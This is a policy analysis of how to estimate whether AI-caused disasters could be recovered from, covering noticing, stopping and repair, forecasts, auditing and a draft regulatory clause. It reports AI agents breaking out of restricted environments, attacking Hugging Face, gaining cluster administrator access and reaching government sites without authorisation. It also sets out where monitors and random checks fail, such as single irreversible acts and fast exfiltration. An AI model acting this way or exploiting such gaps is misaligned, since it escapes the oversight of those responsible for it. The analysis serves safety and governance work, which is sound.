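Setting a separate limit for irreversible harms, or giving them extra weight, requires an estimate of how much of the risk is permanent. Developers can measure part of the answer by timing how long they take to notice and stop a misbehaving model. They have almost no evidence about the rest, which depends on how doctors, governments and voters would cope with an unprecedented disaster.

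### From the first accident to a permanent loss

A disaster that has begun becomes permanent only if people fail to notice it in time, fail to stop it or fail to repair the damage. The non-recovery probability is the chance that at least one of these steps fails:

non-recovery probability = 1 − (chance of noticing in time × chance of stopping it, once noticed × chance of repair, once stopped)

In the invented case, a disaster has a 5 in 100,000 chance of starting and, if it starts, a one in five chance of being permanent. Success rates of 95%, 95% and 89% for the three steps would give that one in five chance. The formula is slightly pessimistic, because some disasters end without anybody stopping them. Each rate must also be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, since a model that was hard to notice may also be hard to stop.

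The people responsible for each step differ from one disaster to another.

| Step | An AI system escapes its developer | A customer attacks a power grid with a model's help | A customer makes a pathogen with a model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The developer's monitors, or the owners of the computers it enters | The developer's monitors, or the grid operator | Mostly doctors and public health laboratories |
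| Stopping | The developer, unless copies are running elsewhere | The grid operator; the developer can also close the account | Governments, through isolation, treatment and vaccines |
| Repair | The owners of the affected systems | Engineers and equipment suppliers | Health services, employers, schools and governments |

A developer can measure how quickly it detects problems and shuts systems down, and can run drills to see how often it succeeds in restoring its systems, but it can't run a drill to test whether a country would contain a new pandemic or regain control of its government.

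Better performance on the measurable steps can reduce the probability of non-recovery only so far. If the developer in the invented case noticed and stopped every disaster, that probability would fall from 20% to 11%, with the remaining risk coming entirely from failed repair. That is still well above the 2% needed to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for permanent harm.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

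Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence about the first step.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models accessed non-public Australian Medicare statistics | 18 June | August | At least 44 days |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| A model in training reached the internet | 20 September | The same day | 15 minutes at most |

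Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's 26 August report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down a service it used for training, which it later restored with restrictions.

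The Medicare case took longer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by writing to what *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) called a general email address. OpenAI said the models had reached no personal health records, so the damage was probably slight. But a victim cannot start repairs until it knows about the damage, and OpenAI gave Australian officials no warning during those 84 days. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt to inform people even when it had only partial information,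 according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Some of the fall from 44 days to 15 minutes is probably rapid progress, but the main change was that OpenAI had started looking. The company told reporters in August that it had always watched its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the Hugging Face model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do.

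Pachocki's explanation is a reason for caution about estimates as well as monitoring. A company that underestimates a model will also underestimate the chance of an accident, and may leave the model unmonitored, which makes an accident harder to notice. Both errors make the risk of permanent harm look smaller than it is.

Coverage can easily matter more than speed. If a company's monitors cover 90% of the work and catch 99% of the incidents in it, they will catch about 89% of incidents overall. OpenAI has widened its coverage considerably since August, but it still covers only most of the work for models somewhat weaker than Astra.

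The table leaves out any failures that OpenAI has not yet found, because they have no detection time to report. Those failures would have the longest delays. Kwon said the company was reviewing agents' tests back to November 2025, which could still turn up incidents that went unnoticed for most of a year.

### Testing the monitors on past behaviour

OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The team would have had ample time to respond.

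The replay is useful evidence, but weaker than a test on a new incident. OpenAI built the monitors after studying this attack, so the monitors ought to recognise it. Diario TI noted that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody had published an independent validation. The agents were also recorded when no monitors were running, and a more capable model that knew about the monitors might behave differently.

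The September incident is better evidence because the monitors caught it while the run was still going. It is also only one case.

In OpenAI's system, a classifier that takes little compute examines the model's internal activity, another model reviews anything suspicious, and an investigating agent can then read the whole record and decide whether to call a person. OpenAI is still assessing whether the classifier can recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. To estimate how much it misses, the company also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic that the classifier doesn't flag.

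Random checks work much better against repeated misconduct than against a single act. If each questionable action has an independent 5% chance of being selected for review, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of examining at least one when a model takes 59 such actions, but only a 5% chance if the model takes only one. When one action is enough to make a harm irreversible, random checks would do little to prevent the harm, though they would help researchers count misses afterwards.

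### How quickly can a developer stop a model?

In September, monitors flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

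OpenAI announced its remedy, Control Room, on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job receives its own ID number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitor or staff member ends the job, Control Room rejects all its later requests. If Control Room fails, the software rejects every request, so a fault would stop research instead of leaving it unsupervised.

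The longest delay between an instruction to stop and the last output is 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

Thirty-five seconds is a good figure, but as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, it counts only from when somebody or something has decided to intervene. The job's ordinary code may also keep running without the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many interventions were false alarms. Control Room would have removed the mechanical delay in September, but not necessarily the confusion about whether to stop.

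OpenAI's targets allow 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 to dismiss it, so with the 35 seconds the whole process might take just over an hour.

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how soon the harm becomes irreversible. It would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, with 30 hours to spare. In the earlier example of a model with 1,000 gigabytes of files, copying them out at 10 gigabytes a day would take 100 days. At one gigabyte a second it would take 17 minutes, finishing before the target time for the first alert. To estimate the probability of recovery, a developer therefore needs to estimate how fast the harm could develop as well as how fast it could be stopped. Limiting the connection speed may raise that probability more than faster monitoring would.

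Stopping one model may also leave the rest of a company's work running. When OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August, the computing power it used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, The Next Web reported, so the total barely changed. That was harmless, but if the fault lay in systems that all the models shared, moving work to other models would not remove the danger.

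### When safeguards fail together

OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can compensate if another fails. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI said it cuts its training clusters off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should be isolated from. Tests like these provide good data because a developer can count the attempts and successes.

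Combining the layers into one probability is harder. Suppose a company has two safeguards, each of which misses 1% of ordinary incidents and 90% of incidents caused by an unusually capable model. If such a model causes one incident in ten, each safeguard fails about 10% of the time. Both fail about 8% of the time because the same incidents defeat both, whereas they would both fail only 1% of the time if their failures were independent.

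A developer that tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would be too optimistic by a factor of eight. Testing the safeguards together against the most capable models available would correct this error, and OpenAI's exercises at least attempt to do so.

### Repair

A company can time some repairs to its own systems, such as replacing stolen passwords, rebuilding a cluster from clean copies and checking that nothing harmful remains. It can also report how long it takes to resume normal work. After the September incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Those 11 days measure how long OpenAI took to strengthen its controls enough to resume, which may be longer or shorter than the time needed to repair the damage.

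Some damage inside a company can't be repaired. Hugging Face can replace the login details that the agents obtained, but nobody can take back information that a stranger has read. Even a perfect record of rebuilding computers therefore wouldn't show that a theft of secrets was recoverable.

The evidence from society is much thinner, and it is mixed. Health authorities contained the 2003 SARS outbreak within months but failed to contain COVID-19. Societies eventually recovered from both, but no adversary was working to make either disease more dangerous. An engineered pathogen might spread faster than SARS or kill a larger share of those infected than COVID-19, and its makers could release another.

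Political recovery has more precedents. Many countries have regained elected governments after dictatorships, as Spain did after nearly four decades. But dictatorships end partly because dictators grow old and depend on soldiers and officials who can change sides. An AI system that held power might have neither weakness, so estimates based on how often human dictatorships end could greatly overstate the chance of recovering from an AI one.

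A small loss of control can also reduce the ability to recover from it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes several ways in which a person or an institution can partly lose the ability to set goals. In one, somebody keeps pursuing unreachable goals and so damages their own capacity to set sensible ones, such as an unemployed person who applies only for jobs they can't get and eventually becomes destitute. In another, the ability to reason is damaged, and the line between partial and complete loss can then be a matter of degree.

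A country that gradually handed its economic planning and its security services to AI systems could follow a similar course. It might be able to reverse the decision in the first year, and perhaps in the fifth, but by the twentieth it might have nobody left who understood the work. An assessor would need to estimate the chance of recovery separately for each stage, because a single figure would not show that delay makes recovery less likely.

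### Apollo's scale for loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most developed attempt to grade these outcomes. It rates 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. It then divides the results into three degrees.

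| Degree | Severity and persistence |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the economic damage that US agencies use to mark a national-level event |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction |

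The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a deviation. In the invented case, the recoverable disaster would be a bounded loss of control, and the permanent disaster would be a strict loss of control if it ended in extinction.

Two scales improve on a single measure of size, since a harm can be large and brief or small and lasting. But Apollo's persistence scale concerns stopping a harm, while permanence also depends on whether the damage can be repaired. A cyberattack that ended within an hour would score low on persistence even if it destroyed records that nobody could reconstruct.

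The scale also omits most of the range between its second and third degrees. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method, so the scale has no obvious place for a permanent loss of control that people survive. They say none of their boundaries are meant to be exact.

The scores also have limited meaning, because both scales run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units and use economic impact as a proxy for the underlying quantities. A harm that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as persistent as one that scores 40, and neither score is a probability of recovery. Stix and colleagues deliberately did not estimate how likely any scenario was. They argued that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, but an assessor needs to know how many of those threats would end in permanent harm.

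Their survey found that definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether people could reverse it. The European Commission's code uses the term for events that people might reverse, while the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, uses it for events with no clear path back. Two experts who agree about the risks could therefore give very different probabilities if they have different definitions in mind.

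### Quantitative models and expert judgement

Risk modellers in other industries have established methods for the whole chain, but Ziosi and colleagues found that the use of these methods in frontier AI was still comparatively limited in 2026. They also reported that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer that hasn't listed these misuse scenarios can hardly estimate how many of them society would recover from.

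Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates of rare and novel catastrophic risks either rest on debatable assumptions or have to allow for great uncertainty. The result is often a very broad plausible range with no clear cutoff. They recommend adequate margins of safety and qualitative assessments alongside quantitative estimates.

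A wide range for the probability of non-recovery can make a rule useless. If assessors put that probability between 2% and 50%, the hypothetical release scores between 5.4 and 15 in 100,000 at a weight of 5. The limit is 10 in 100,000, so the rule could either allow or block the release.

Expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probabilities from specialists, can fill gaps in the data. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a team of top virologists on a demanding test, and fell back to about 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted a set of safeguards.

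This is close to what a risk limit needs, because it gives probabilities, links them to a measurable ability and estimates the effect of safeguards. But it doesn't estimate whether the harm would be recoverable. The 1.5% includes both an epidemic that a health service ends in a year and one from which civilisation never recovers. Biology also has some of the best data, so estimates for loss of control are likely to be worse.

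Another weakness of elicitation is that people are not very consistent about events they have never seen. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. A similar error in a non-recovery probability would be enough to change the decision in the invented case.

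### What forecasts imply about non-recovery

Forecasters have rarely estimated the chance of recovery directly. Some have estimated the chances of a catastrophe and of extinction separately. Dividing the second by the first gives the implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction.

The best source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. It had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They made forecasts, debated them and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as at least 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with the ratio added.

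| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, specialists in the field | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, specialists in the field | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

Specialists thought an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as superforecasters did. The two groups were much closer on the chance that such a catastrophe would be final, which specialists put at 25% and superforecasters at 18%. The invented case's 20% lies between these estimates. Both groups also thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to be final than a nuclear one. That seems reasonable, since an AI system, unlike a nuclear explosion, could keep pursuing the survivors.

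Dividing a group's median extinction probability by its median catastrophe probability is a crude way to estimate how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 5%. The medians are 10% and 1%, which implies that one catastrophe in ten ends in extinction. But the individual ratios are 100%, 1% and 25%, with a median of 25%. The tournament would have produced a better estimate if it had asked people for the conditional probability directly.

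The tournament's catastrophe, at about 800 million deaths, is also far larger than the disasters in company frameworks. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths. If disasters on that scale were 20 times as likely as the tournament's catastrophe, and the probability of extinction stayed the same, the share ending in extinction would fall from 25% to a little over 1%. Developers therefore need a separate estimate for each size of disaster, because applying 25% to every severe harm would overstate the permanent risk and applying 1% to the largest would badly understate it.

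Counting only extinction errs in the other direction. If the specialists also saw a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe whose survivors never rebuilt, and a further 2% chance that AI permanently took control without killing many people, the probability of permanent harm would rise from 3% to 6%. The total would rise from 12% to 14%, because the 12% already includes the first outcome but not the second, in which too few people would die. Permanent harm would then make up 43% of the total instead of 25%. The 1% and 2% are invented, and the answers to the tournament's two questions aren't enough to tell whether they are too high or too low.

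Newer surveys have better definitions but don't provide both figures needed to estimate the chance of recovery. The AI Impacts survey includes permanent disempowerment, which is closer to the meaning of permanent harm. It has no matching question about catastrophes from which humanity recovers, so its results can't be used to calculate what share of catastrophes would be permanent. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI discuss their reasons at length. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%. That study also concerned the final outcome rather than the chance of recovery, and its two estimates differ by more than 150-fold, which makes them of little use for setting rules.

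The tournament's forecasts date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters today might well give different figures for both catastrophe and extinction, and nobody knows whether the ratio would rise or fall. Repeating the two questions, with a third on permanent loss of control, would cost little compared with most of the research companies do on their safeguards.

### Three hundred recoveries

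Suppose the limit for irreversible harm is a hundred times lower than the limit for recoverable harm. If a release uses its whole allowance for recoverable harm, the chance that any harm it causes is irreversible can be no more than about 1%. A company relying on experience instead of forecasts would want to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

If 1% of disasters were unrecoverable, the chance that n independent disasters all ended in recovery would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 299. So the company would need 299 recoveries in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A record of 100 straight recoveries would still be weak evidence, because a 1% rate would produce it 37% of the time.

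| Non-recovery probability to rule out | Recoveries needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure would raise the requirement for 1% from 299 cases to 473, assuming that anybody was left to count them.

Developers could collect 299 cases for the steps they control. A company that ran one shutdown drill every working day would need about 14 months, and automated drills would take much less time. The drills have to resemble real incidents, though, and a new model may invalidate the old results. A company that replaced its model every month would have to run about ten drills a day to complete 299 on each model.

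The number of trials needed would also depend on whether the company tested the steps together or separately. Testing the whole sequence would take 299 trials without a failure to show that it fails less than 1% of the time. Testing noticing, stopping and repair separately would take about 900 such trials of each step, because each could fail no more than about a third of 1% of the time if the total is to stay below 1%.

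Too few cases exist for disasters that affect a whole society. Historians can list plagues, famines and wars from which survivors rebuilt, but there are far fewer than 299 comparable cases, and none involved advanced AI. The absence of human extinction from the list is also uninformative, because nobody would have survived to record it. Records of single societies are less biased, since some of those societies did disappear, but their neighbours often survived to resettle the land.

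Assessors could reasonably need fewer past recoveries than this arithmetic implies, because they have other evidence. Engineers, for example, trust a backup system partly because they understand how it works. A company might also settle for a best estimate instead of 95% confidence. Under a standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the best estimate of that rate after n recoveries and no failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which reaches 1% after 98 recoveries. That is still too many to expect for pandemics or lost governments. Understanding how recovery works is a good reason for confidence in restoring a computer cluster from backups, but a poor one for confidence in regaining control from an AI system more capable than its developers, because that is where understanding is poorest.

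### When a small error reverses the decision

Under the weighted rule, putting a disaster in the wrong class changes the score. With a weight of 5, the invented release passed with 9 in 100,000, under the limit of 10. Suppose the assessors were too hopeful and a fifth of the risk they called recoverable is really permanent. They might have assumed, for example, that a country would restore its elected government after a long blackout, when in one case out of five it would not. The recoverable risk falls by 0.8 to 3.2 in 100,000, and the permanent risk rises by 0.8 to 1.8:

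3.2 + (5 × 1.8) = 12.2 in 100,000

The release now fails by a wide margin, even though the model has not changed and the total chance of a disaster is still 5 in 100,000.

An error of a fifth is more than enough to do this. Each 1 in 100,000 that moves from recoverable to permanent adds 4 to the score, so the release fails if more than 0.25 in 100,000, or one-sixteenth of the recoverable risk, moves. The release therefore passes if the non-recovery probability is at most 25%, the same figure that the tournament's AI specialists implied.

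| Non-recovery probability | Where the figure comes from | Score at a weight of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Superforecasters | 8.6 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 20% | The invented assessors | 9 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 25% | AI specialists | 10 in 100,000 | Passes exactly |
| 36% | A fifth of recoverable risk reclassified | 12.2 in 100,000 | Fails |
| 43% | AI specialists, with the invented additions | 13.6 in 100,000 | Fails |

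The tournament's figures apply to much larger disasters, so they do not determine whether the release should pass. But they show that careful, informed people can disagree by enough to reverse the result.

The effect depends heavily on the weight. At a weight of 2, the release would score exactly 10 even if every disaster were permanent, so the classification could not make it fail. At a weight of 10, it would fail once the probability of non-recovery passed 11%. Separate limits can be just as sensitive to classification. With a permanent limit of 1 in 100,000, the invented release is exactly at the limit, and moving any more risk into the permanent class would put it over.

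A strict premium therefore requires a more accurate estimate of recovery than a mild one. At ratios between about 1 and 2, which the economics of waiting supports, a developer could be badly wrong about recovery and still make the same release decision. At a ratio of 10 or 100, the decision would depend on recovery, the part of the chain that developers are least able to measure.

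## Who should classify a harm as recoverable, and how should the rule be written?

An irreversibility premium gives developers an incentive to classify harms as recoverable. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of recoverable harm and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of permanent harm, and its assessors find a scenario with a probability of 5 in 1,000,000. The scenario exceeds the limit fivefold and blocks the release if they classify it as permanent, but uses only a twentieth of the limit if they classify it as recoverable. Outsiders would struggle to challenge an optimistic classification because they have little evidence about how countries recover.

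The higher the premium, the more a company gains by classifying a harm as recoverable. When it moves a 1 in 100,000 risk from the permanent class to the recoverable one, its score falls by 1 in 100,000 if permanent harm has a weight of 2, and by 9 in 100,000 if the weight is 10. This can distort the result even if everyone is honest, because people who want to release a model will tend to find the case for recovery more persuasive than people who gain nothing from the release.

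### What experts say about conflicts of interest

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set limits on AI and who should check them. Their white paper, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, was written by researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford. They invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 of the 379 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

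| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| State bodies should verify | 0.89 |
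| AI companies should verify | 0.79 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement about conflicts of interest received the second-highest rating of all 98. It said only that such conflicts can influence a process, which is easy to agree with, so the rating doesn't show how often they do. The sample was not random, and the survey did not ask about recoverability. But more than a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the worry is probably not confined to the industry's critics. The participants didn't want to exclude companies from checking, though they rated checks by accredited outsiders higher. They were much more hostile to companies setting the thresholds alone than to companies doing checks.

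Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want independent bodies to help set AI thresholds as well as check whether a model has crossed them. They point out that governments don't let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They also doubt that industry-wide initiatives count as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

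### Presuming that harm is permanent

Lawyers deal with poor evidence partly by using defaults, or presumptions. A presumption is what a decision-maker must assume until somebody proves otherwise, so it determines who loses when the evidence is weak. Because criminal courts presume innocence, an unconvincing prosecution fails. Most presumptions are rebuttable (enough evidence can overturn them), but some are conclusive.

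Article 7(2) of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, including how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission may never treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. The rule therefore puts a broken wrist, which can heal, in the same group as a death.

This makes sense for the Act, where reversibility is one factor among several and the question is only whether reversal would be easy. It would work badly as a rule for sorting disasters into recoverable and permanent ones, because nearly every disaster in the companies' frameworks would kill or injure people and so count as permanent. The two limits would become a single stricter limit, and a company would no longer benefit from paying for vaccine stockpiles or manual controls on a power grid.

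A rebuttable default avoids that. A harm counts as permanent, with a non-recovery probability of 100%, until the developer shows otherwise. Partial evidence can lower the probability part of the way. In the invented case, the whole 5 in 100,000 would start in the permanent class, so at a weight of 5 the release would score 25 in 100,000 and fail. To pass, the company would have to show that the non-recovery probability is at most 25%.

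Treating a harm as permanent unless recovery is proven will sometimes delay a useful release when recovery is likely but hard to prove. It also gives companies a reason to omit scenarios, since leaving an unproven one off the list is the easiest way to improve the score. Outside assessors therefore need the power to add scenarios as well as to judge those the company supplies.

### Who could check the claim?

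Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. In her view, companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. The default would help with the first problem, because a company would have to make a specific claim about recovery before it could benefit from one. It would not solve the second problem, so the default would usually still apply to loss of control.

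Several kinds of outside checker already exist, but none has the job of judging whether a harm would be recoverable. Some could judge whether a company would notice the harm and stop it.

| Checker | Could it check noticing and stopping? | Could it check society's recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluators under the EU Code | Only where tests of the model bear on it | No |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Yes, if they choose to study it | Not in their present work |
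| OpenAI's four assessors | Partly | No |
| The auditor in the White House accord | Yes | No |
| Third parties under California's law | Only if the developer asks them to | Only if the developer asks them to |

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must generally have qualified outsiders test their models, unless, for example, a similar model has already proved safe enough or they can't find anybody suitable. These outsiders measure what a model can do and tends to do, not whether hospitals could cope with an epidemic. Signatories must also justify to the EU's AI Office why they find the remaining risk acceptable. The Office could then question an optimistic claim about recovery, but the company doesn't have to get an outsider to check the claim first.

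Anthropic has given outsiders the deepest access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. With access to incident records, METR could check how long Anthropic took to notice past failures and whether staff could have stopped them.

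The first results show how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which has little to do with recovery. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers advance faster. Records of shutdown drills and detection times would help competitors much less, so Anthropic would have a weaker reason to redact them, though some details might still help an attacker.

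Evaluators' publication rights are weakest on biological risk, where they would matter most for checking a claim about recovery. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, would be better placed than METR to judge whether a country could contain an engineered epidemic. But NDTV reported that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, whose evaluators study narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards.

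OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers. One claim is that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable, which bears directly on whether a harm would be noticed in time. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

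Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This assessment covers the developer's part of recovery fairly well. It would cover the classification of harms only if a company made classification one of its controls, and even then the auditor could just confirm that staff had followed the procedure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could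 have very different audits.

Despite its penalties, California's law doesn't require large developers to commission an audit. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The state could enforce an outside check on recoverability only if a company had written one into its own framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, and NDTV reports that this concerns experts. Amodei now wants auditing and embedded evaluators to be among the main principles of legislation. A law could also have a regulator appoint the assessors and recover the cost from the companies.

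A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest further by dividing the work between a public body and the developers. Whether a region recovers from a long blackout depends on its engineers, spare parts and government, and hardly at all on which company's model the attackers used. A public body with the relevant expertise could estimate the chance of recovery once, and every developer would have to use that figure. Each developer would then need to supply evidence only about noticing and stopping, which it can test. However, a government that wanted its national companies to win a race might choose generous figures. Schuett and colleagues' participants preferred panels that include academics and civil society over governments acting alone, and publishing the reasoning behind each figure would also help.

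### What a safety case for recovery would contain

A safety case would have to state the claim precisely enough that someone could disprove it. "Society would recover from a cyberattack" is too vague. A better version would be "if customers use this model to attack a power grid, there is at most a 10% chance that the affected region will not have returned to its former condition within ten years". The developer would then divide the claim into parts and give evidence for each. A good safety case also lists the facts that would undermine its argument, which safety engineers call defeaters.

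| Part of the claim | Supporting evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of scenarios is thorough | Outsiders search for other routes to harm and find none of importance | An outsider finds a likely route that the company missed |
| Somebody notices in time | Monitors catch incidents that outsiders stage without warning | Monitors catch them only after the harm would have become irreversible |
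| Somebody stops it | Repeated shutdown drills on the current model | Copies run on computers that the developer can't reach |
| Society repairs the damage | Recoveries from similar disasters; tested backups and spares | The repair plan depends on equipment that the attack would destroy |

Drills on an older model would be weak support, and so would a natural epidemic cited as evidence about an engineered one. The assessor should not let strong evidence elsewhere in the table offset weak support, because excellent shutdown drills don't help if nobody notices the harm.

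METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a precedent for outside scrutiny of such an argument. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the argument after seeing drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic also claimed that its conclusion covered future models within a stated scope. A recoverability claim needs a similar boundary and should lapse as soon as a model falls outside it. Anthropic's claim, however, was about catastrophic outcomes in general and did not distinguish recoverable ones from unrecoverable ones.

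### A model clause

The clause below is a draft for a regulator. A company could adopt it voluntarily, but would have to let someone else choose the assessor. The limits are illustrative and come from the invented case.

1. *Definitions.* Severe harm means at least 1,000 deaths, or damage that the schedule treats as comparable, including a lasting loss of human control in which nobody dies. Severe harm is recoverable if the surviving society regains roughly its former condition within the recovery period, judged by the slowest measure in the schedule. All other severe harm counts as permanent.
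2. *Default.* The company must count all severe harm as permanent until the assessor accepts evidence that some of it would be recoverable. The company must then use the highest non-recovery probability that is consistent with the evidence.
3. *Recovery period.* The period is ten years from the start of the harm. A series of attacks with the same model counts as one harm.
4. *Limits.* The company may not release or use a model if this would raise the yearly probability of severe harm from all its models above 1 in 10,000, or the yearly probability of permanent harm above 1 in 20,000. Both figures include harm that the year's activity sets in motion but that begins later. The schedule sets lower limits for larger harms and keeps the ratio at 2.
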